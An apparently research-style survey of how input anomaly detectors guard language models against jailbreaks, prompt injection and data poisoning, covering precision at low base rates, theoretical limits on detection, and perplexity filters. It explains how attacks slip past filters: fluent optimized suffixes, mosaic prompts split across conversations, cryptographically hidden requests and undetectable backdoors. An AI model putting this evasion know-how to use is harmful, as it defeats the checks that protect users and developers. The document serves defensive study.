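# What input anomaly detectors can and cannot catch in language model security

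## What these detectors do and which attacks they face

An input anomaly detector is a program that scores text on its way into a language model and flags it when the score passes a set limit. Developers put these detectors in front of chatbots, inside software that lets a model read email or browse the web, and in the pipelines that prepare training data. Some of the text that reaches a model comes from people who want the model to misbehave, and models do not reliably tell that text from the rest. The system can block flagged text, hold it for a person to review, or start a slower and more careful check. Much of the vocabulary comes from spam filtering and network intrusion detection, which are older, related techniques.

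### Where a detector sits

The simplest place for a detector is between a user and a model. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a set of tests for detectors in this position, treats the detector as a gate that receives one piece of text and either blocks it or passes it on unchanged. The gate keeps no record of earlier requests and never receives the model's answer. This makes it easy to add to an existing product, but it also means the detector has only the text to judge by, even though a question about how attacks work may come from a security teacher or an attacker.

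An agent is a language model that can use tools to search a mailbox, open web pages or read files, and then act on what it finds. For agents, the detector checks each tool output before the agent reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measures how this screening affects ordinary work. In one test, a bank customer wants a bill paid and a password changed. The tool that changes the password returns a short confirmation, and PIGuard, a publicly released detector, gives that message the maximum score of 1.00. A system that drops flagged outputs would fail this task even though there was no attack. False alarms also add up, because an agent reads several outputs per task and a single flag can stop the task. On harmless outputs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of outputs but would have stopped 59.8% of tasks.

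A detector can also screen the text a model will be trained on. Developers collect much of that text from the open web, where anyone can publish. A single false alarm matters less here, because dropping one harmless page from a huge collection has almost no effect, but harmful text is harder to find. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning that poisoned data may be very difficult to find in a large training corpus.

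### Who writes the text, and what they want

The main threats differ in who writes the hostile text and in what that person is after.

| Threat | Who writes the text | Where it arrives | What the writer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The user's own prompt | Output that the model's safety training tells it to refuse |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The user's own prompt | A model that follows the user's text over the developer's instructions |
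| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | A web page, email or tool output | A model that follows the third party's text over the user's or developer's instructions |
| Data poisoning | Anyone who can place examples in training data | The training data | A trained model that misbehaves, often only when a trigger appears |

A trigger is the word, phrase, style or topic that switches on the behavior planted by poisoning.

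People often confuse jailbreaks with injections, partly because writers define them differently. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers build injections, defines a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by how it works. A customer who gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has performed an injection, because the answer is harmless but breaks the shop's rules. Getting dangerous advice from a model that has no developer instructions is a jailbreak, since there are no instructions to override. Many attacks are both. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses a narrower definition, in which the injected text always comes from a third party, and compares the attack to a phishing email. The shop customer's attack would not count under that definition, so two published figures for "prompt injection" may describe quite different attackers.

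Indirect injection works because a model receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST likens the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old way of inserting commands into a database. AI companies try to rank inputs by source. In the scheme that Damianakis and Psounis compiled from vendors' documents, a developer's prompt has high authority, a user's message has medium authority, and a web page or tool output has none. A detector that reads only the text can't use that ranking unless someone supplies it. The same order to send a file is ordinary in a user's message but suspicious in a product review.

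Unlike the other attacks, poisoning begins during training. The attacker plants text in the training data, and the model may show no visible problem until a trigger appears in a prompt, perhaps months later. NIST gives the examples of a planted phrase that acts as a universal jailbreak and one that makes a model summarize badly whenever it appears. A defender can try to catch the attack in the training data and again when the trigger arrives, but the text may look harmless both times.

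### Three families and two ways of learning

A perplexity filter uses a reference language model to measure how unlikely a text is. It flags text that is too unlikely, on the theory that some attacks contain strings no person would write.

Some detectors represent text as numbers, using either an embedding, which places similar texts close together, or the hidden states that a model computes as it processes the text. They flag text whose numbers are far from those of ordinary text, or text that a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, classifies as suspicious.

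A classifier guard is a separate model that developers train or prompt to label text as safe or unsafe. Guards range from small models that only label text to large general-purpose models prompted with a written policy.

A detector's training data matters at least as much as its family. Anomaly detection in the strict sense learns only what is normal. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines anomalies as the inputs x for which p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺ is the probability density of normal data and τ is a small threshold. Nobody knows p⁺ for human language, so the detector approximates it from a sample of ordinary text that excludes attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a detector of this type. Its designers fit a statistical model to harmless prompts alone,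 then set the threshold so that a chosen share of those prompts, say 1%, would score above it.

Attack classifiers learn from labeled examples of attacks and harmless text. The detector in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), for example, is a light classifier trained on hidden states from labeled jailbreaks and harmless prompts. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same distinction in intrusion detection, separating detectors that treat everything unusual as suspect from those whose designers decide in advance what is forbidden.

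An anomaly detector can catch an attack that nobody has seen before if the attack looks odd, but it also tends to flag odd text from harmless people, such as text in a rare language or a pasted log file. A classifier can learn to let such text through, but it learns whatever its example attacks have in common, which may not be what made them attacks. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise language models, found that specialized jailbreak detectors react to the form of a jailbreak rather than to harmful intent. Each of these detectors flagged, on average, more than a quarter of harmless requests written in the typical form of a jailbreak.

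Perplexity filters are usually anomaly detectors in the strict sense, guards are attack classifiers, and detectors built on embeddings or hidden states can be either. The term "input anomaly detector" can be used broadly to cover all of them, since they are placed at the same points in a system and do the same job.

### Signatures and scores

Both approaches need a signature, meaning a measurable property whose distribution differs between attacks and ordinary traffic. A run of garbled characters or a peculiar pattern of hidden states can be a signature. A natural-looking attack is one whose text, taken alone, has the statistics of ordinary text, such as a request buried in an email and worded as a colleague would word it. Ruff and colleagues draw a related distinction between low-level anomalies, such as typos, and semantic ones, such as a news article posted in the wrong place. Semantic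 anomalies can lie very close to normal cases in the raw data. In a photograph's pixels, for example, a dog with cat-like fur may be closer to a given cat than a cat of another breed is. Natural-looking attacks pose the same difficulty, because a detector that measures only the surface of the text finds little to distinguish them from ordinary text. They may still leave a signature elsewhere, for instance in the hidden states or in a mismatch between the text and the user's task, but researchers have to measure this for each attack.

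A detector flags an input when its score crosses the threshold. Changing the threshold changes both the detection rate, which is the share of attacks flagged, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs flagged. A detector that flags everything scores 100% on both, so neither rate means much alone. Liu therefore reports detection rates at the threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate.

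Researchers also use the AUC (area under the curve), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, which *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes from how well it decides what to allow or block. A detector can do much better at ranking than at deciding. For example, if it scores 1% of harmless inputs above every attack and the other 99% below every attack, its AUC is 0.99, but any threshold that catches even one attack also flags that 1% of harmless inputs.

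The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It describes the whole system rather than the detector, because an injection can get past a detector and still fail if the model ignores it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) counts an injection as successful only when the model visibly complies, so an answer that quotes the injected text or warns about it does not count. Shire and Kim count any attack that gets past the detector as a success. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 272 studies of prompt security in *SoK* and found that measured success depends on the target model, the attack and defense settings, the sample of prompts, and the judge that decides what counts as harmful. A low rate sometimes means only that the model could not understand a scrambled request. Most attempts fail. In two public competitions that Damianakis and Psounis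 examined, about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. The detector catches 95 attacks and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs, so 0.94% of its 10,094 alarms are real attacks.

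In general, if π is the share of inputs that are attacks (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real, known as precision, is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

When attacks are rare, 1 − π is close to 1 and precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 95 would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. In the same example, reducing false positives would raise it far more if the detection rate stayed at 95%, though in practice a stricter threshold usually lowers the detection rate.

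| False positive rate | False alarms | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusions in 1999. He assumed a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected that staff faced with many false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm. Shire and Kim found the same effect in a modern injection detector, whose precision fell from 0.893 to 0.070 when the share of attacks fell from one input in ten to one in a thousand. The AUC does not reflect this drop because it does not depend on the base rate, as *Evaluating Deception,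 Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out in a discussion of defenses against deception.

Real base rates are poorly known and vary widely. Damianakis and Psounis cite a web scan that found just over 12,000 injections in 1.2 billion addresses, about 1 in 100,000, which is a tenth of the rate in the example above. At that rate, the same detector would raise roughly a thousand false alarms for each injection it caught. An agent that attackers have singled out could face a far higher rate. Flagged inputs can still be useful when most are false alarms. In the worked example, they make up about 1% of the traffic but include 95 of the 100 attacks, so a slower and more accurate check could start there. Automatically blocking all of them would turn away about 10,000 harmless inputs.

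### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence about detectors often disagree. A theorem can show that no detector of a certain class will work under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Results on a fixed test set show that a signature exists in the collected attacks, and results on data from unfamiliar sources show whether the detector learned features of attacks or only of its training set. Adaptive attackers, who change their attacks in response to the defense, test whether the signature survives attempts to remove it. Liu, who used only attacks that do not adapt, calls the resulting detection rates upper bounds. Deployed systems provide real traffic and base rates, but nobody can count the attacks that went unnoticed.

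## What theory says about the limits of detection

Theory can answer some questions about detectors without experiments. One result, which can be proved in a line of algebra, limits every detector that reads only the text. Others apply to detectors that learn only from ordinary text or have less computing power than the model they protect. Most of these are worst-case results, so how much they matter in practice depends on how well real attacks fit their assumptions.

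### A ceiling set by overlap

Statisticians treat detection as a hypothesis test. A text arrives, and the detector has to decide whether it came from the distribution of ordinary text, Q, or the distribution of attack text, P. With its threshold fixed, a detector amounts to a set A of texts that it flags. Its detection rate d is P(A), the probability that an attack falls in the set, and its false positive rate f is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one set:

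TV(P, Q) = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Since the detector's own set is among those in the maximum, it follows that

d − f ≤ TV(P, Q).

If the distance is 0.05 and the operator tolerates 1% false positives, the detector can catch at most 6% of attacks. More training data or a larger guard model would not raise this limit, because it comes from the texts.

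The same inequality limits the AUC, which is the area under the detector's curve on a plot of d against f. The curve cannot rise above f + TV or above 1, so the AUC is at most 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| Distance between attack and ordinary text | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6% | 0.549 |
| 0.25 | 26% | 0.719 |
| 0.50 | 51% | 0.875 |
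| 0.90 | 91% | 0.995 |

These are ceilings, and a real detector may fall well short of them. Nobody can measure the distance for whole texts directly, because there are too many possible texts, but a detector's test results give a lower bound on it. If a detector catches 90% of the attacks in a test set it did not train on, with 1% false positives, then the distance between those attacks and those harmless texts is at least about 0.89. A good score is therefore evidence that the collected attacks differ measurably from the harmless texts. A poor score is weaker evidence that they do not, since another detector might find a difference that this one missed. A perplexity filter, for example, reduces each text to a single number, which can shrink the distance but never increase it. If the perplexities of attacks and ordinary text overlap, that limits perplexity filters but not the other families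 of detectors.

The bound holds for any P, but the attacker chooses P. An attacker can bring the distance to zero by sending only ordinary text, though most ordinary text does not make a model misbehave. The practical limit on detection depends on how small the distance can get while the attack still works, which the inequality does not determine. That minimum surely varies by attack. A garbled string is easy to separate from normal traffic, but an attacker's question may match a security teacher's word for word, in which case the distance is zero.

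### What context changes

The bound applies to whatever the detector receives. If the detector also receives the text's source, the user's task or the earlier messages, P and Q become distributions over the text and that context combined, and the distance between them stays the same or grows.

Suppose half of a system's inputs are user messages and half are product reviews. Harmless requests to send a file appear in 20% of the messages and 0.1% of the reviews. An attacker plants such a request in a review, worded exactly as an honest user would word it. A detector that uses only the text must flag every such request to catch every attack, so it also flags about 10% of harmless inputs. If its false positive rate is limited to 1%, it catches only about 10% of the attacks. A detector that also uses the source can flag only the requests found in reviews, which catches every attack with a false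 positive rate of 0.05%.

A record of earlier requests can help in the same way. If one message from an attacker is at distance 0.05 from ordinary traffic, twenty independent messages from the same account could be at a distance of up to 0.64. A gate that keeps no such record, like the one Shire and Kim test, cannot use this larger distance. Context helps less when an attacker plants text where instructions are normal, such as in a shared to-do list, because the mismatch is smaller.

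### Why improbable text is not the same as dangerous text

If a defender knew both the distribution of attacks, P, and the distribution of normal inputs, Q, the best detector would flag texts with a high ratio P(x)/Q(x). This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. An anomaly detector in the strict sense has only an estimate of Q, so it flags texts with low Q(x), on the assumption that attacks are among them. This approach has two problems that a better estimate of Q would not fix.

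The most probable inputs can themselves be abnormal. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. In practice nobody will see 100 heads, because there are vastly more mixed sequences. Information theorists call these mixed sequences the typical set, meaning those whose average log-probability per symbol is close to the average for the whole distribution. Similarly, a long text that keeps repeating one phrase can be highly predictable and still look nothing like normal traffic. A detector that flags only low-probability inputs would pass it, but a typicality test could catch it because it also flags inputs whose probability is unusually high.

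The other problem runs deeper. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, asked what would happen if a detector knew the true density of normal data exactly. They started from a modest principle: with unlimited data, the verdict on an input should not depend on which of several equivalent ways someone used to write it down. Density violates this principle. If an invertible function f rewrites each input x as f(x), the density becomes

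p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and its determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it. In one dimension, for instance, one can replace every value by its percentile. No information is lost, but every value now has density 1 and nothing stands out.

Le Lan and Dinh proved that a rewriting of the inputs can give each one almost any density, so that outliers look more normal than normal inputs. Typicality tests fail too, because converting inputs to percentiles makes every one perfectly typical. Fixing the final distribution in advance, say as a standard bell curve, does not help, because a rewriting can swap a normal input with an outlier and leave the overall distribution unchanged. In a 15,625-pixel image they built, most people would pick out the white pixels among the near-black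 ones as odd, but by the true density the outliers were pixels of a particular dark gray.

The proof covers continuous inputs, but text is discrete. Le Lan and Dinh point to a similar problem for text, whose probability depends on arbitrary choices such as how a model splits words into tokens or which language the writer uses. The result applies more directly to detectors that estimate densities over embeddings or hidden states, which are continuous. The representation these detectors use depends on the choice of model and layer, and an input that is far from the normal cluster in one layer may not be far from it in another.

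Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design input features to defeat density methods. Many detectors work well on a given representation, but their success is an empirical fact about that representation and the attacks tested, and a better density model will not turn it into a guarantee. The remedy Le Lan and Dinh find most promising is to score each input by the ratio of two densities, one for normal data and one for a background of possible anomalies. These ratios do not change when the representation does, but they require a guess about what anomalies look like, so the defender is again using the ratio test with P unknown.

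### Learning to detect without examples of attacks

A learning algorithm might not need that guess if it had enough ordinary text. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies this possibility for out-of-distribution detection, the task of spotting inputs from a source that the training data did not include. The algorithm trains only on ordinary data. In the paper, the task is learnable if, as the training set grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best available rule, at a guaranteed rate that holds for every combination of ordinary and unfamiliar data under consideration.

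If a detector must handle every possible combination of ordinary text and attacks, the task is not learnable for any non-trivial set of rules. The main reason is that honest users and attackers can write the same texts. The best rule lets those texts through when attacks are rare and flags them when attacks are common. A training set of ordinary text contains no information about how common attacks will be, so no algorithm can learn from it which rule is right.

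Fang and colleagues also proved an impossibility result for normal and unfamiliar data that never overlap. The result applies when the available rules have limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), can accept unboundedly many inputs as normal, and include, for any given input, at least one rule that flags it. Roughly, a finite sample leaves large regions unexplored, and the unfamiliar data could lie in any of them.

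They also found that, for fully connected neural networks and data that do not overlap, the task is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Prompts of limited length form a finite set, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per prompt, there are about 10^5,000 of them. A guarantee that depends on ever-larger samples may therefore be of little practical use. Their theory also supports detecting images whose content and style clearly differ from the training images, but natural-looking attacks tend to resemble ordinary prompts.

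A longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extended the impossibility results to the AUC and concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, and that different settings need different detectors.

The definition of learnability is demanding. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, note that OOD detection works reasonably well in practice, although the theory is very pessimistic. They distinguish between uniform learnability, which loosely means that one sample size must be enough for every case, and non-uniform learnability, which loosely means that the sample size may vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement.

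A defender of a language model also faces only the attacks that people write, not every conceivable distribution, so it makes sense to collect examples of those attacks and train a classifier on them. The examples get around the theorem by supplying information that it assumes the detector lacks, but the classifier has no guarantee for attacks unlike its examples. The theorem undermines the promise that pure anomaly detection will catch whatever is new.

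### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) tests many defenders' assumption that spotting a manipulated input is easier than handling it correctly. The paper studies adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Its detector is a classifier that can also reject inputs. The detector is robust at distance ε if it labels the original image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε of it.

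Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is equally robust at distance ε/2. It works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the possibly altered image. If the detector gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always succeeds when the alteration is at most ε/2, because the original image is then within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. Every image in the search range is at most ε from the original, so any label the detector gives it is correct. The search would take far too long in practice, but it needs no extra training data. A similar argument turns a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε. If one ignores computing time, building a detector that is robust to alterations of a given size is therefore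 as hard as building a classifier that is robust to alterations half that size.

The theorem can be used to check published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector reportedly reached 75% robust accuracy on a standard set of small photographs. By the theorem, this implied that a classifier could reach 75% against alterations half as large, but the best known result was 30%. Either the designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough or their tests were too weak. Most had tested only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors with stronger ones. Where designers had proved their robustness figures mathematically, the figures fit the theorem well, with 37% for a detector and 39% for a classifier facing alterations half as large.

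The theorem requires a distance metric on inputs and a correct label that small changes should not affect. If distance between texts were measured by the number of edited characters, the argument would cover attacks that make small edits to a harmless prompt. In most jailbreaks and injections, however, the attacker writes a new text or inserts whole sentences, and nothing keeps the result close to an original. Tramèr's proof therefore sets no numerical limit on prompt detectors. It is still a reason to be cautious about high detection rates on fixed attacks, which were a poor guide to robustness even in a field with exact definitions and standard test sets.

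### Filters weaker than the model they protect

The total variation bound allows the detector unlimited computing time. Real filters have to be fast, so two kinds of text could differ greatly even though no fast filter could tell them apart. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to prove that this can happen.

By their theorem, first posted in July 2025, for any source of innocent prompts with enough variety, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that can make the model produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from the innocent ones. An attacker can also produce the adversarial prompts about as quickly as an honest user produces innocent ones.

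The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a cryptographic object that is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to open, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have several candidates and generally think the assumption is reasonable, though nobody has proved it. Because the model has more computing power than the filter, it has time to recover a request hidden in a puzzle that the filter does not have time to open.

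The assumption that a filter has less computing power than the model it protects is easy to defend. If the filter were as capable as the model, the developer could use it in place of the model, but would then have to ask what keeps the filter safe. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds that guard models are in practice much smaller than the models they protect, because large ones would add delay and cost. It gives the example of Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard model with about 12 billion parameters.

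The theorem is more open to challenge on its choice of model. The proof shows that some language models are impossible to filter, but it uses a model whose behavior Ball and colleagues themselves call contrived. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result by presenting it as true of any filter-based system. A company that filters prompts to its own model only needs a filter that works for that model.

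Ball and colleagues give two answers. The first is that an outside body that imposes filters without access to a model's weights needs a method that works for every model, so a single counterexample defeats it. This argument is sound for guarantees but doesn't address typical performance. The second is that cryptographic weaknesses that looked artificial have later turned up in real attacks. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that many regarded as a theoretical curiosity until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

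There is some evidence that the gap matters outside the proof. The published version includes small experiments in which attacks that exploit the gap got past real guards more often, and Quanta Magazine describes related work against commercial chatbots. These attacks are far simpler than the theorem's, and the theorem's guarantee that prompts look innocent does not apply to them. They support the general point that a model can understand a request that its filter cannot, but they do not show that anyone can produce prompts for an ordinary commercial model that are provably impossible to distinguish from innocent ones.

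The theorem covers only filters that use less computation than the model and have no access to its internals. It therefore doesn't rule out a filter that spends as much computation as the model does, or a detector that reads the model's hidden states, but it doesn't show that either would work. Ball and colleagues also have stronger variants of the theorem for models that cooperate with the attacker. For example, if the model and the attacker share a secret key, no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can recognize the attacker's prompts, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. These variants matter mainly to someone who distrusts the model itself.

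### Judging what a text means

Some filters try to judge an input's meaning rather than its surface form. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can correctly judge every input by what it would do. Users can send a language model programs, or instructions that amount to programs, and by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial behavior.

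Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply, because real inputs have limited length and real computers have limited memory. They regard it as a sign that detection is hard in practice and cite the long struggle to recognize malicious software. That comparison also supports using detectors, because antivirus programs are useful even though they cannot be perfect. Although undecidability rules out a method that is always right, it still allows one that is right on nearly all of the programs people send, or one that blocks whatever it cannot verify and accepts more false alarms.

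Glukhov and colleagues also proved a result that does not assume unlimited length, but it concerns filters on a model's output. It assumes that the model can re-encode its answer in any reversible way the user requests, and that the filter must treat an encoded harmful answer as harmful. Any permitted answer could then encode a harmful one, so a consistent filter has to allow everything or nothing. This standard is extreme, since even the word "yes" could be a forbidden message. They state that they have no matching impossibility result for input filters.

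Glukhov and colleagues' most relevant argument for input detectors concerns mosaic prompts, in which a user splits a harmful request into parts, asks for each part in a separate conversation, and assembles the answers. For instance, malicious software may consist of functions that are each common in legitimate programs. Each request can come from the same distribution as ordinary requests, so the total variation distance in the bound can be zero for a single input even when the full set of requests is revealing. A better detector for single inputs would not help. The defender would have to connect the requests, which is harder if the attacker uses several accounts or services. Poisoned training examples that are harmless individually are hard to detect for the same reason.

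The attack works only if the attacker knows how to divide the task and put the pieces together. Glukhov and colleagues illustrate this limit with letters. Any forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but asking a model for them one at a time is useless to someone who doesn't already know the text. The attack helps most when the structure is common knowledge and the parts take work to produce. Glukhov and colleagues give worked examples but no data on how often real attackers do this, and they say the risk needs to be judged case by case. Their assumptions are still easier to meet than those of the cryptographic results, because the attack doesn't require a special model or depend on an unproven conjecture.

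### Backdoors that nobody can find by inspection

The results so far concern text that arrives while a model is in use. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that it can be impossible to find a planted trigger by inspecting the model beforehand, so a defender may not know what to screen for.

They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns a classifier that performs well in tests but contains a backdoor. With a secret key, the company can change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, and so obtain approval. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of the result:

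- When the bank can only run the classifier, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any model. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered and original models differ is as hard as forging a digital signature.
- When the bank can also read the weights and training data, a trainer can still hide a backdoor in certain simple kinds of model. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell the result from an honest model.

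An input detector will struggle to catch inputs that trigger this kind of backdoor, because it cannot learn the trigger from the model and a triggered input is very close to an ordinary one. Adding random noise to each input before classifying it can disrupt the backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are.

The proofs concern classifiers and a dishonest trainer who controls the training process. Someone who only slips examples into a training set has much less power, and Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suspected that backdoors planted by poisoning would usually be detectable. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a version of this for attacks in which the secret rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, meaning the responses paired with them. Training a model to recognize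 triggers is a way of learning the rule that defines them, so a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used could repeat the procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the poisoned model will not learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's model distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction reached 85% to 93%. When the rule was designed to be hard to learn, both stayed near chance (50%). On three published backdoors that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics to avoid detection, the defender reached 80% to 88% accuracy, about the same as the attacker.

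This removes the cryptographic barrier for a large class of poisoning attacks, but it assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and finding them is often the main difficulty. Kaneko also tested a defender who had to find likely triggers by probing the poisoned model. This worked when the trigger combined a few strings, but it took more examples as the number of strings grew. With ten strings, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The proof also does not cover attackers who tailor the training inputs themselves to a secret key, or who can alter the weights directly.

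## Perplexity filters on fixed sets of attacks

The theory doesn't establish how much real attacks differ from ordinary text. Some of the earliest measurements for modern language models used perplexity, because a perplexity filter needs no examples of attacks and almost no extra computation. In experiments in 2023, perplexity filters seemed to be a nearly complete defense against one well-known kind of jailbreak, but they missed jailbreaks written by people. Later tests have confirmed this weakness.

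### How a filter scores a text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. For a text x of t tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where the sum runs over all t tokens and p is the probability that the reference model gave each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step.

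Suppose a text has twenty tokens, nineteen with probability 0.25 and one with probability 0.0001. That token is 2,500 times less likely than the others, but it raises the perplexity of the whole text only from 4 to about 5.9. In a much longer text, the increase would be close to zero. A windowed filter avoids this by cutting the text into short stretches, scoring each one and keeping the highest score.

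| Text scored | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens, one of them odd | 4.2 |
| 20 tokens, one of them odd | 5.9 |
| A 10-token window around the odd token | 8.7 |
| A 4-token window around the odd token | 28 |
| The odd token alone | 10,000 |

Measuring perplexity over short windows makes brief anomalies stand out, but it does the same for rare surnames and typing errors. ONION, a test for planted triggers, removes one word at a time and checks whether perplexity falls.

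### Why optimized suffixes stood out

Many early automated jailbreaks took a request that a model would refuse and added a string found by an optimizer, a program that searches for tokens that make the model more likely to comply. The best-known method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient, 2023), optimized for compliance but not readability, so its strings were usually gibberish in which each token was improbable given the ones before it. A string of such tokens is much easier to spot than a single one. If twenty tokens with probability 0.25 precede twenty with probability 0.0001, the perplexity of the full text is 200.

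In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a small older model, to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts produced with GCG and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000. All scored above 200 except those that still contained the optimizer's starting placeholder, a row of exclamation marks. These exceptions scored below 18 because repetition is easy to predict, and they did not work as attacks.

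These numbers overstate the usefulness of a simple threshold, because some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, whereas suffix attacks are long because they contain a complete request plus the added string. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. They compared the two methods by F2, a score that combines detection rate and precision and gives more weight to detection rate. A threshold of 1,000 scored 87.2%, and the classifier scored 94.2%. In the test set, the classifier caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexities like those of ordinary prompts.

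Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a plain filter and one with ten-token windows on five small chat models. They set each threshold at the highest score of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so that neither filter would flag these requests without a suffix. Both filters caught virtually every optimized suffix, but they also flagged many ordinary instructions. The plain filter flagged 6.3% of them on average, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9% on average and 16% on one model. At 8.9%, the service in the earlier example would get about 89,000 false alarms from a million inputs containing 100 attacks. Jain and colleagues called the filter "heavy-handed" on its own and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defenses.

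Jain and colleagues also added fluency to the attacker's objective, but the optimizer could not satisfy both aims. With a small weight on fluency, the attacks nearly always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With a larger weight, the suffixes worked no better than no suffix at all. Jain and colleagues limited this finding to the optimizers available at the time, and it no longer holds because newer optimizers can write fluent suffixes that still work.

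### What remains when the suffix is fluent

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, measured how well perplexity separates attacks from harmless prompts with similar perplexities. They collected 1,012 attacks from five optimization methods, some of which aim for fluency, and picked 1,012 harmless prompts with the same spread of perplexities as the more fluent attacks. On six open models, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUC between 0.46 and 0.51, which is about chance. The matching almost guarantees this result, so it does not predict how a filter would perform on ordinary traffic. But the matching does show that harmless text in the same range is easy to find, and it lets the researchers test whether anything else distinguishes the attacks.

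Windowed perplexity still reached an AUC between 0.77 and 0.91 at the best window length for each model. That length was one token for two of the models, ten for three and fifteen for one, so a defender would have to tune it. Windows of twenty tokens consistently did worse because they averaged the suffix with the harmless text around it.

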